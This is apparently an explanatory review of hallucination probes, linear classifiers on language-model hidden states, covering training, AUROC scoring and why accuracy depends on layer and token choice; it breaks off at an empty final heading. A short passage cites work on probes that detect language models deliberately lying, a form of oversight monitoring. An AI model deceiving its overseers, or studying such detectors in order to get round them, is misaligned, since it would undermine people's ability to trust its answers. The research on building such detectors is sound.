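# Why hidden-state hallucination probes depend on particular layers and tokens, and what this means for generalisation

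## How a hallucination probe works and how its transfer is tested

Large language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they give fluent, confident answers that are false or that go beyond the document they are supposed to summarise. One way to detect this is with a hallucination probe, a small classifier that takes some of the numbers the model computes while producing an answer and outputs a probability that the answer is wrong. The language model stays fixed, so training a probe takes little compute, and running it adds very little to the compute the model already uses.

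Probes often do well on questions that resemble their training questions, but many do much worse on a new dataset or kind of task, and researchers disagree about why. Their performance also depends on which of the model's hidden states they use.

### The grid of hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid with one column per token and one row per layer.

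*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) used OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden-state vector. A 20-token answer in that model produces 640 vectors, one for each token at each layer, or about 2.6 million numbers. The Qwen 2.5 model used in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per vector.

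Information in the grid moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, illustrate this with the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the", where the vector for "plays" can draw on "Mike" and "Trout" but not on "for". A cell early in a sentence therefore holds no information about how the sentence actually ends, so many probes use a token at or near the end.

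### Building a probe

The simplest probe is logistic regression on a single cell. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, use this form, with or without the constant b:

p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here h is the hidden state at the chosen layer and token, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot product w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. The probe adds b to this sum, and the function σ maps the total to a probability between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The vector w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, called the probe direction, and the output depends only on how far h lies along it.

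Training means finding the w and b that best fit a set of labelled answers. Azizian and colleagues minimise the average, over the training answers, of

log(1 + e^(−y(w · h + b)))

plus a penalty on large weights. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. (They give +1 to correct answers, which only reverses the sign of w.) The expression is close to zero when the total has the right sign and is large, and it grows steadily as the total moves in the wrong direction. The penalty is there because a probe with several thousand weights can easily fit accidents of its training set. Some researchers use a small neural network in place of the linear formula, which lets the boundary between correct and wrong answers curve.

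In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) used a careful version of the usual method. They asked a small open model each question from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, 32 times with some randomness and kept the distinct answers. They labelled an answer correct if it roughly matched the reference text and wrong otherwise. They recorded the hidden states at every layer from the tenth upwards and trained a separate probe for each layer. They split the questions into non-overlapping sets of 20,000 for training, 2,000 for choosing the layer (the validation set) and 2,000 for testing. They chose one layer using the validation set and kept it for every later test, including tests on other datasets.

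Both precautions guard against inflated scores. If a researcher tries every layer on the test set and reports the highest score, that score depends on a choice of layer that a user could not make in advance. And because each question has up to 32 answers, splitting the answers at random would put the same question in both the training and test sets.

The labels used to train and test probes are imperfect, and the rules for assigning them differ between papers. Bhandari and colleagues' text match counts a request for clarification as a wrong answer. Their models made such requests far more often on PopQA, a dataset about obscure and often ambiguous entities, than on TriviaQA. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, treat an explicit "I don't know" as truthful. Azizian and colleagues had another language model judge the answers. Since a probe learns to predict the labels it is given,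 part of a drop in performance between two datasets can come from the labelling rule working differently on them.

### Scoring a probe

Most of these studies report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random correct one. Suppose a probe gives three wrong answers the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers the scores 0.7 and 0.3. The wrong answer scores higher in four of the six possible pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means every wrong answer scores above every correct one. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score correct answers above wrong ones.

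Computing a probe's accuracy or using it to flag answers requires a cut-off score, whereas AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks answers. A probe can rank new answers quite well and still misclassify many of them because its old cut-off no longer fits.

### Which token

Three positions in the text come up often. One is the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the question but has not started the answer. A probe there predicts whether the answer will be wrong before the model generates it, a setting that Mrykhin and Malykh call "to-be-generated".

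A probe can also read the hidden state at the last generated token, which can draw on the whole answer. Studies differ slightly on which token this is. Azizian and colleagues tested both the special token that ends the output and the token just before it. In some early runs, Levinstein and Herrmann compared a sentence's full stop with the word before it and found little difference.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) introduced the exact answer token, a token that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, which lies on a river", that token is "Hartford". Probes often score highest at this position, but a program first has to find the answer inside free text.

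### Wrong in what sense, and in whose text

"Hallucination" can mean a factual error, which is a false statement about the world, or an unsupported statement, which a given text does not back up, whether or not it is true. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a summary that adds information missing from the article, which most researchers who work on summaries call a hallucination even if the information is correct. Conversely, a summary that repeats an article's mistake is supported by the article but factually wrong.

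Unsupported claims and factual errors plausibly leave different traces in a model's hidden states. A model can check support by comparing the answer with text in its input, whereas recognising a factual error depends on what it learned in training. Good transfer on one is therefore weak evidence of transfer on the other. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) trained linear probes to detect whether the last sentence of a document was supported by the rest, and found only a minimal loss of accuracy when moving them between two collections of news articles. This is encouraging for checking news summaries, but it isn't evidence about trivia questions. Even for support, *Grounding Probes* (2026) points out that the training and test halves of RAGTruth, its main benchmark, share a single annotation convention, so a high score there cannot show whether a probe tracks support or the annotators' habits.

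Studies also differ in who wrote the text. In the paired-example setting, researchers give the model correct and wrong texts to process. In the other, the model generates its own answers and researchers label them. Supplied texts are easier to control, since half can be true and half false with nearly the same wording. But users want to catch the model's own errors, and the first well-known probe of this kind did worse on those.

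### The first probe and the negation test

Azaria and Mitchell trained and tested their 2023 method, SAPLMA, on 6,084 true and false statements about six subjects. They made most of the statements by filling in a sentence from a table, and made the false ones by swapping in a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). Their probe was a small neural network that read the model's hidden state at the final token of the statement. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed by learning facts about one subject, such as cities. At the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking OPT directly, after showing it a few labelled examples, gave about 54%. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that the models have an internal representation of whether a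 statement is accurate, whatever its subject.

Accuracy varied by topic. With OPT, the probe reached about 81% on cities and companies but only 61% on animals. Azaria and Mitchell then had OPT write 245 sentences, which three people fact-checked. On these, the probe's accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, although tuning the cut-off on some of the new sentences raised it to between 65% and 71%. The best layer also changed from the 20th to the 28th, for which they had no good explanation. They suggested that OPT's sentences were harder to classify because they were often vaguer than the supplied ones. For example, OPT wrote that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, which the fact-checkers marked false although it is true in winter.

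Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar results on the original statements. Then they added "not" to some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and flipped the labels to match. The table gives the accuracy of their probes at three late layers.

| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 (last) |
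|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, original | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| The same, after adding negated company statements to the training data | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies, original | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Companies, negated | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| The same, after adding negated scientific facts to the training data | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Azizian and colleagues describe the loss as roughly 20%, which fits the average when the training data included negated statements from the other subject, along with the original versions of the test statements. Without that data, the probes lost 42 to 45 percentage points on scientific facts and 17 to 31 on companies.

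Five of the six probes without that help did worse than chance. A probe that had lost its signal would score about 50%, so these probes were still responding to something, probably the parts of the sentence that stay the same when "not" is added. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that goes with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere. *Truth is Universal* later took this failure as its starting point and reported a classifier with 94% accuracy on simple true and false statements.

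### What can change between training and test

SAPLMA passed a test on new subjects but failed one on new grammar, so saying that a probe "generalises" means little without a description of how the test data differed from the training data. Papers often use "out of distribution" for both small and large differences.

The narrowest transfer test uses new questions from the same dataset. Bhandari and colleagues trained an ordinary probe, a small neural network, to classify answers as correct or wrong from Gemma-2-2b's hidden state at the last token of the answer. It scored an AUROC of 0.77 on unseen TriviaQA questions.

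The next test uses a new dataset for the same task. Without retraining, the same probe scored 0.65 on questions from HaluEval and 0.54 on PopQA. All three datasets contain short factual questions, which the model answered from memory. The size of the drop depends on the model. With Llama-3.2-3B, the scores were 0.75 on the original dataset, 0.69 on HaluEval and 0.64 on PopQA.

Testing a probe on a new task changes what counts as a correct answer. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a linear probe on two of three datasets (trivia, school mathematics problems and multiple-choice medical questions) and tested it on the third. For Gemma 3 12B, the probe scored 0.55 on trivia, 0.51 on medicine and 0.57 on mathematics, barely better than guessing. When tested on the kind of data they were trained on, their linear probes for Qwen3 8B scored between 0.70 and 0.78. The comparison is rough because the models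 differ, but the gap is wide. Mrykhin and Malykh attribute the drop to differences in answer format and type of error.

The cleanest test of transfer to a new language keeps the questions the same. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) translated 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, into Arabic, then trained detectors in one language and tested them in the other. Scores fell for all six language models, by amounts that varied a lot with the model and the direction of transfer. Their detector combined the model's token probabilities with measures of how hidden states and attention change from layer to layer, all rescaled separately for each language, so it was more complex than a probe that reads one layer at one token position. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tests something closer to that plain probe.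 It trains logistic regression on Hindi or English and applies it to Hinglish, a mixture of the two, at the same layer and token position.

Testing a probe on "a new model" can mean two things. In the strict sense, a probe trained on one model's hidden states is applied to another's. With raw hidden states, Deng and colleagues found that this gave AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52, about the same as guessing. This is unsurprising because the 500th number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the 500th number in another's. Researchers can get round this by learning a translation between the two spaces, as *HalluWord* (2026) did for six models that handle both images and text. It fitted each translation on two models' hidden states for the same supplied answers, without hallucination labels, and could then reuse each model's probe on the other five.

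In the looser sense of transfer, the probe is still applied to the model it was trained on, but that model processes answers that other models wrote. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports strong transfer of this kind, with scores typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of those on the model's own text. This result doesn't conflict with the near-chance scores in *CHORD*, because the probe still uses the same model's hidden states.

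## Why probes often work best in the middle layers

When researchers train a separate probe at each layer, accuracy usually rises through the early layers, stays high for a range of layers and dips slightly near the output. This range often starts around the middle of the network, but its exact depth varies between models and datasets, as does how much accuracy is lost by picking the wrong layer.

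### Where accuracy peaks

Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, measured such curves for three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models read supplied answers, and the probes used the last token of each answer. On three benchmarks of ordinary text, the best layers were about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (layers 13 to 18 of 32), but between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the way through Qwen2.5-7B (layers 19 to 25 of 28).

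These figures are imprecise because each score rests on only about 80 answers. Aiersilan used 400 items per benchmark and kept a fifth of them for testing. On HaluEval, Llama's curve was almost flat at 0.998 from layer 12 to layer 24, so the exact position of its maximum means little. On a fourth, synthetic benchmark of simple facts, Llama's best linear probe was at the last layer, but several late layers scored about 1.00.

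Peaks also appear when models write their own answers. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label answers by comparing them with reference answers. On WebQuestions, a set of short questions about people, places and other entities, their detector did best around layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 of the 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, and four-fifths of the way through Gemma-3-4B. For step-by-step reasoning, *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports peaks at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B. On Qwen, AUROC then falls slightly, from 0.867 to 0.848 by layer 26.

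Part of each layer is a feed-forward network made of thousands of units called neurons, and each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the hidden state. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) scored neurons by how differently they behaved, on average, before correct and wrong answers. To test the effect of depth, it then trained linear probes on the top-scoring neurons from all layers up to a cut-off, and moved the cut-off deeper. Both steps used the last token of the prompt. The paper labelled answers by matching them against reference answers and used another language model to judge the rest.

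Probe scores were low with only the early layers, rose as the middle layers were added, and then levelled off. In five of six cases (three models, each tested on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA), the best probe used neurons from only the first 50% or 75% of layers. Each cut-off keeps all the earlier layers, so these results show that the late layers add little to the earlier ones, but the late layers may still contain useful information. Most of the top-scoring neurons were in the middle-to-late layers, and Derogar Odolou and colleagues suggest that many of them repeat information already available earlier.

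The table compares the best layers from several of these experiments. Aiersilan's rows are for linear probes.

| Test | Llama 8B (32 layers) | Mistral-7B (32) | Qwen2.5-7B (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, supplied answers (Aiersilan) | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| HaluEval, supplied answers (Aiersilan) | 15 | 18 | 19 |
| FEVER, supplied claims (Aiersilan) | 17 | 14 | 20 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*) | 16 | – | 20 |
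| CounterFact, before the answer (Derogar Odolou and colleagues) | 31 | 25 | 21 |

Qwen's best layer barely changes between rows. The best layers for Llama and Mistral are much later in the last row, but that row uses a different dataset and token position, as well as a slightly older Llama, so the reason is unclear.

Some models don't fit the pattern. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds that probes applied just before the answer starts work best 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small, 25% through Pythia-6.9B and 85% through Qwen2.5-7B. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues report that deeper layers carry the stronger signal in LLaMA-2-7B, whereas Bhatnagar and colleagues found a peak at layer 14 in its chat version. But Salehmohamed and colleagues were detecting unsupported answers to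 questions about a passage, as judged by another model. They also inferred each layer's importance from a probe that combined all the layers, which doesn't show how well each layer would do alone.

### How much the choice of layer matters

The best layer also differs between datasets for the same models. Mrykhin and Malykh searched for the best layer separately on each dataset, for three sizes of Qwen3. With probes applied near the end of the answer, the median best layer was 68% of the way through the network for trivia, 69% for mathematics and 89% for medicine. In the 36-layer model, a layer chosen on trivia would be about eight layers too early for medicine.

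How much accuracy this loses depends on how flat the curve is. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lose at most 0.02 AUROC compared with the best layer for each dataset. That estimate assumes a new probe for every dataset, since Aiersilan tested each probe only on the dataset it was trained on. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that layers close to the best one score nearly as well, and that averaging the predictions of several layers adds less than 0.01.

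In tests by Derogar Odolou and colleagues, a layer chosen on one dataset was at best slightly better than the final layer on two others. They found the best layer on CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts, and then trained new probes at that layer on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, these probes scored within 0.003 of final-layer probes for all three models. On TruthfulQA, they scored about 0.02 higher for Mistral and Qwen, which is no more than the variation between different splits of the data, and 0.003 lower for Llama.

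### Three proposed reasons for the peak

One proposed explanation is that models have recalled the relevant facts by the middle layers. A probe can't detect whether a statement is true until the model has computed something that depends on its truth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested this by giving models true and false statements that took different amounts of work to check. For simple facts such as "The city of Paris is in France", probes on Llama-3.1-8B were almost perfect by the early to middle layers. The signal appeared much later for arithmetic, and it also appeared late for statements that required counting, such as those about how many of five listed cities are in Germany.

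Their two-city task has the same wording as the longer counting tasks, but the model can solve it by checking two facts directly, and its curve looked like those for simple facts. This strengthens the case for the proposal, because it suggests that the amount of computation matters more than the type of sentence. The proposal explains why accuracy rises, but not why it would fall again once the model has the information.

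The fall could happen because the late layers mainly serve to predict the next token. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that signals about the model's own confidence disappear in the last few layers because choosing the next token doesn't require them. Consistent with this, Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layer's distance from the output varied less with model size than its fractional depth did. For probes near the end of the answer, the median best layer was 9, 11 and 7 layers from the output in models with 28, 36 and 64 layers respectively. A final stage of roughly fixed length would produce this pattern. However, the median distance ranged from 3 to 15 layers across datasets, and the small gains over the final layer in *NeuroActiSep* suggest that the model often loses little of the signal.

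A third idea is that middle layers represent text in a richer or more compact way, which would help with many tasks besides detecting errors. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that middle layers encode rich information across many models. They then turn several versions of the idea into rules for choosing a layer, so that they can compare them.

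### Turning the explanations into rules

Wang and colleagues began with four hypotheses. Middle layers might contain rich information about meaning, features suited to the task, information compressed to remove redundancy, or simply a lot of information. Each hypothesis suggests a quantity to measure at every layer.

They measured richness with RankMe, which estimates how many independent directions a set of hidden states uses. For task features, they trained a probe and took three measures. The first is validation loss, the probe's error on held-out questions. The other two use the gradient, which gives the change in the probe's weights that would reduce its error fastest. The relative gradient norm compares the gradient's size with that of the weights, and the signal-to-noise ratio measures how consistent the gradient is. They measured compression with curvature, which is the average angle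 by which a path through the hidden states of successive tokens turns at each step.

They used intrinsic dimension to measure the amount of information. This is the smallest number of coordinates needed to describe where a set of points lies. A point on a bent wire in a room has three coordinates, but its distance along the wire is enough to locate it. Similarly, hidden states made up of 4,096 numbers may need far fewer than 4,096 coordinates to describe them.

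Wang and colleagues estimated this dimension from nearest neighbours. Take the hidden states of many answers at one layer. For each one, let r1 be the distance to its nearest neighbour and r2 the distance to its second nearest. If the points are spread evenly through a space of dimension d, the ratio μ = r2/r1 follows the rule

P(μ > x) = x^(−d), for x ≥ 1

In two dimensions, a quarter of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, only about one point in a thousand does. Ratios close to 1 are therefore a sign of high dimension. If μ is the ratio of the two distances and d is the dimension, then log P(μ > x) = −d log x, so fitting a straight line to the observed ratios gives an estimate of d.

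Picking the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension proved unreliable, because intrinsic dimension often peaks in the middle layers and then again, usually higher, near the output. Wang and colleagues suggest that the middle peak reflects abstract meaning, while the late peak comes from details of wording that return as the model prepares to predict the next token.

Their own rule picks the "first effective peak". It checks every local peak in the curve, from the shallowest to the deepest, and rejects a peak if the dimension keeps rising soon afterwards and ends up higher. With their usual look-ahead of seven layers, a peak at layer 10 fails if the dimension rises at every step from layer 11 to layer 17 and is higher at layer 17 than at layer 10. The rule picks the shallowest peak that passes, or the shallowest peak overall if none does. It needs no correctness labels, although training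 the probe does.

### How well the rules worked

Wang and colleagues trained a small neural network at each layer, using the last generated token. They tested five question-answering datasets, three of which include a passage with each question. They counted an answer as correct if it exactly matched the reference or if another language model judged it correct. For two summarisation datasets, they took the labels from TrueTeacher, an automatic method for checking summaries against their source. The table gives the average AUROC of the probes at the layers selected using each rule.

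| Hypothesis | Layer chosen | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich meaning | Highest RankMe | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Task features | Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Task features | Highest relative gradient norm | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
| Task features | Highest signal-to-noise ratio | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |
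| Compression | Lowest curvature | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Amount of information | Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Amount of information | First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |

The models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The first-peak rule has the best average in every column, but on Llama's question answering it is effectively tied with validation loss, at 0.7253 against 0.7250. Validation loss did better on TriviaQA alone, at 0.786 against 0.752, and on average for a smaller, one-billion-parameter Llama model, at 0.711 against 0.706. The first-peak rule's advantage is clearer on summaries, especially for Mistral, though its AUROC of 0.608 for Llama is still weak.

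On Llama's question answering, the worst rule for choosing a layer scored 0.12 below the best, a much larger gap than the 0.02 that Aiersilan estimated for a sensible fixed layer. Moving the probe to the end of the first sentence raised Llama's scores by even more. The first-peak rule also saves some computing, taking about 10 seconds to apply to all 32 layers, compared with 30 seconds to train and validate a probe at each one. For anyone who already has labelled answers, that difference hardly matters, so the main reason to use the rule is its better result on summaries.

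### What the rules show about causes

The first-peak rule can find good layers even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Wang and colleagues designed it after seeing that the curves had two peaks. The simpler prediction, that the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension should be best, did poorly. Their explanation therefore depends on the claim that the middle peak reflects meaning and the late one reflects wording, which needs separate evidence.

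To test it, they trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the chosen layer and at the three layers on either side. Besides predicting correctness, the probes were trained to detect sentences with a swapped word, and to classify news stories by topic and Wikipedia entries by category. The chosen layer scored highest or tied for highest on swapped words and news topics, but all seven layers scored between 0.817 and 0.825 on the first task and between 0.983 and 0.984 on the second. Only the Wikipedia task showed a large difference between layers, and the layer just before the chosen one scored highest on it. The test shows that the chosen layer represents meaning well, but gives little evidence that it does so better than the layers around it.

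A rule's failure doesn't refute its hypothesis either, because the rule may rely on a poor measure. RankMe may be a poor measure of rich meaning, for example, and curvature a poor measure of compression. Validation loss does well, but it directly measures how well a probe works at each layer, so its success can't explain why some layers work better.

Image models provide some indirect evidence that late layers in language models focus on predicting the next word. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on an image model, which has no next word to predict, and the classifier's accuracy kept rising to the final layer. This is only suggestive, because image and language models differ in many other ways. A stronger test would change what a language model's late layers have to predict, keep the rest as similar as possible, and see whether accuracy still drops in those layers.

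### Choosing a layer for a different task

Wang and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset. A user with no labels for a new task has to reuse both the old probe and its layer, and a layer that works well on the training data may transfer badly.

Poulis and colleagues tested this directly with supplied statements, training probes on simple facts at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and applying them to other tasks at the same layer. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the kind they were trained on. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning their ranking was almost completely reversed. By the middle layers, they ranked both kinds well. Validation on the original kind of statement couldn't have revealed this problem, because all these layers looked equally good. Depth can't fully explain failures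 on negation, though, since Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed at layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model.

*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a smaller shift. Its probes were trained on simple statements and their negations, then tested on fourteen new datasets that included statements joined with "and" or "or". The best layer for probing Llama-3.1-8B moved from 14 to 16.

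One of the closest tests on answers that models write themselves uses computer code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) counted a program as correct if it passed its tests, and chose the probe's layer using only the training benchmark. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, a linear probe trained on programming-contest problems scored 0.656 on practical tasks that use software libraries, compared with 0.688 for a probe trained on those tasks. The loss was much larger in the other direction, where the probe trained on practical tasks scored 0.697 on contest problems, compared with 0.844 for the probe trained on contest problems.

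One comparison suggests that layer choice is not the main problem, though a better layer might have reduced these losses. Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program was right, and tested them on a new programming language. One probe was ordinary, and the other read only a six-dimensional part of the hidden state, chosen because it controlled the verdict. In 13 of 18 comparisons, the six-dimensional probe did better at most of the layers tried than the ordinary probe did at its best layer, chosen in hindsight.

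Bhatnagar and colleagues fixed layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B for their tests across four question-answering datasets, instead of tuning the layer for each target dataset. Their detector, a small neural network that reads all the question and answer tokens at that layer, mostly scored between 0.75 and 0.93 on datasets it wasn't trained on. These scores are encouraging, but layer 19 is next to the layer that had performed best on one of the four datasets, and results from one layer can't show whether others would transfer better or worse.

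Choosing a layer by validation can produce a probe that generalises poorly, as research on detecting deliberate lies shows. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two of the detectors. At those layers, both detectors did little better than chance on most of the other tests, so the main results use layers 22 and 36, which were chosen with role-play data.

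None of these studies trains hallucination probes at every layer on a model's own answers to one kind of task and then tests every probe on another kind of task. It is therefore unclear whether the layers that work best on the kind of task used for training also work best on a different one.

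## Why probes often work best at the answer tokens

Changing which token a probe reads can affect its accuracy more than moving it to a neighbouring layer. Probes often work best at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in the earlier example. The main evidence comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, which tested four models on ten datasets.

### Accuracy across layers and tokens

The researchers tested the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on ten datasets, including trivia, questions about film casts, mathematics problems, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and several tests of common sense. The models answered in free text, always choosing the most likely next token. On nine datasets, the researchers counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer before any wrong alternative. On the tenth, another language model judged the answers.

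The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and token, from the end of the question to the last generated token. Each probe took the output of a layer's feed-forward network as input, because early tests found no significant difference between using this output and using the full hidden state. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, the map of AUROC scores was similar on nearly every dataset. Scores were high just after the prompt, fell as the model began generating, peaked at the exact answer tokens and rose again slightly at the end. The other models gave similar maps.

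The table shows the scores of the two chat models at four positions, using the layer that did best on validation data for each position. Winobias tests whether a model can tell which of two workers, such as a developer and a designer, a pronoun refers to.

| Probe position | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, Math | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
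| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Next-to-last generated token | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last generated token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

On TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last generated token to the exact answer raised its score by 0.14 for Mistral but only 0.02 for Llama. The average gain across all 40 combinations of model and dataset was 0.09. The exact answer did better in 38 of them and slightly worse in the other two, which were the base models on film casts. The largest gain was for the base version of Llama on Winobias, from 0.59 to 0.91.

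When the exact answer had several tokens, probes worked better at the last token than at the first, and about as well at the token right after the answer as at the last one.

Focusing on the answer also helps simpler detectors. One ignores hidden states and rates a text by the lowest output score the model gave to any of its tokens. For Mistral's chat version on TriviaQA, applying this detector only to the exact answer tokens raised its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75. Part of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out words that don't affect whether the answer is correct. Despite the similar maps, the same paper found that probes transferred poorly between tasks that need different skills.

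### Before the answer

The hidden state at the end of the prompt is computed before the model answers, so it can reflect only how likely the model is to answer correctly. If the model samples several answers to the same question, a probe at this position gives them all the same score. Its within-question AUROC, which compares correct answers only with wrong answers to the same question, is therefore exactly 0.5, because ties count as half.

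Such a probe can still do well across different questions. Suppose half the questions are easy, and a model has a 90% chance of answering each of them correctly, but only a 30% chance for each of the rest. A probe that could only tell easy questions from hard ones would have an AUROC of 0.81.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained linear probes at this stage on trivia questions, using models from three families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted the models' success on new trivia questions and other factual-knowledge datasets, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. The probes' scores also correlated strongly with whether a model replied "I don't know".

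Success is harder to predict when the model reasons at length before answering. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, using hidden states from the end of the prompt to predict success over five attempts. A linear probe scored 0.64 and a small neural network 0.76. The paper suggests that reasoning changes the hidden states so that a straight boundary no longer separates success from failure well, although a curved one recovers some of the lost performance.

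Once the model has started to write, a probe can distinguish between attempts at the same question. Kirin (2026) tested this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using a model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The model had to classify a statement as true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. Kirin averaged the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens, leaving out any text that already stated an answer. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities.

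Much of that score could come from recognising hard questions. On 1,164 further questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. But when Kirin compared correct and wrong answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time, so it detected something besides difficulty, though this comparison used only 73 pairs of held-out answers. A language model fine-tuned to read the same opening text did about as well, so much of the information was in the text itself.

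Kirin originally placed the probe just before the line where the model formally gives its final answer. A later check found that in 56% of responses, the model had already stated the correct conclusion by then. A probe at that point may be evaluating an answer already in the text instead of predicting one.

### Before and after the answer in Hindi and English

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* compared probes at the last token of the prompt with probes at the last token of the answer for three chat models. Each question came with a passage, and the models gave short answers in English, Hindi or Hinglish. The study counted an answer as correct if its token-level F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was at least 0.5. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes trained and tested in the same language, with the best layer chosen in hindsight.

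| Model | English, prompt | English, answer | Hindi, prompt | Hindi, answer | Hinglish, prompt | Hinglish, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.769 | 0.811 | 0.956 | 0.973 | 0.932 | 0.949 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.755 | 0.894 | 0.947 | 0.990 | 0.893 | 0.977 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.771 | 0.837 | 0.968 | 0.983 | 0.962 | 0.981 |

The answer position did better in all nine cases, and also in all six tests of transfer to Hinglish. Probes trained on English scored 0.92 to 0.94 on Hinglish at the end of the answer and 0.88 to 0.92 at the end of the prompt. Probes trained on Hindi scored 0.96 to 0.99 at the end of the answer and 0.94 to 0.95 at the end of the prompt.

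The high scores for Hindi and Hinglish should be treated with caution. Mistral gave only 17 correct answers to 2,242 Hindi questions, so its 0.990 is a rough estimate. The study made its Hinglish questions by replacing some words in the Hindi questions with English ones. The Hindi training data therefore included a version of every Hinglish test question, which may help explain why Hindi probes transferred better than English ones. These problems affect both token positions, so the comparison between positions is more reliable than the scores.

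### At the answer

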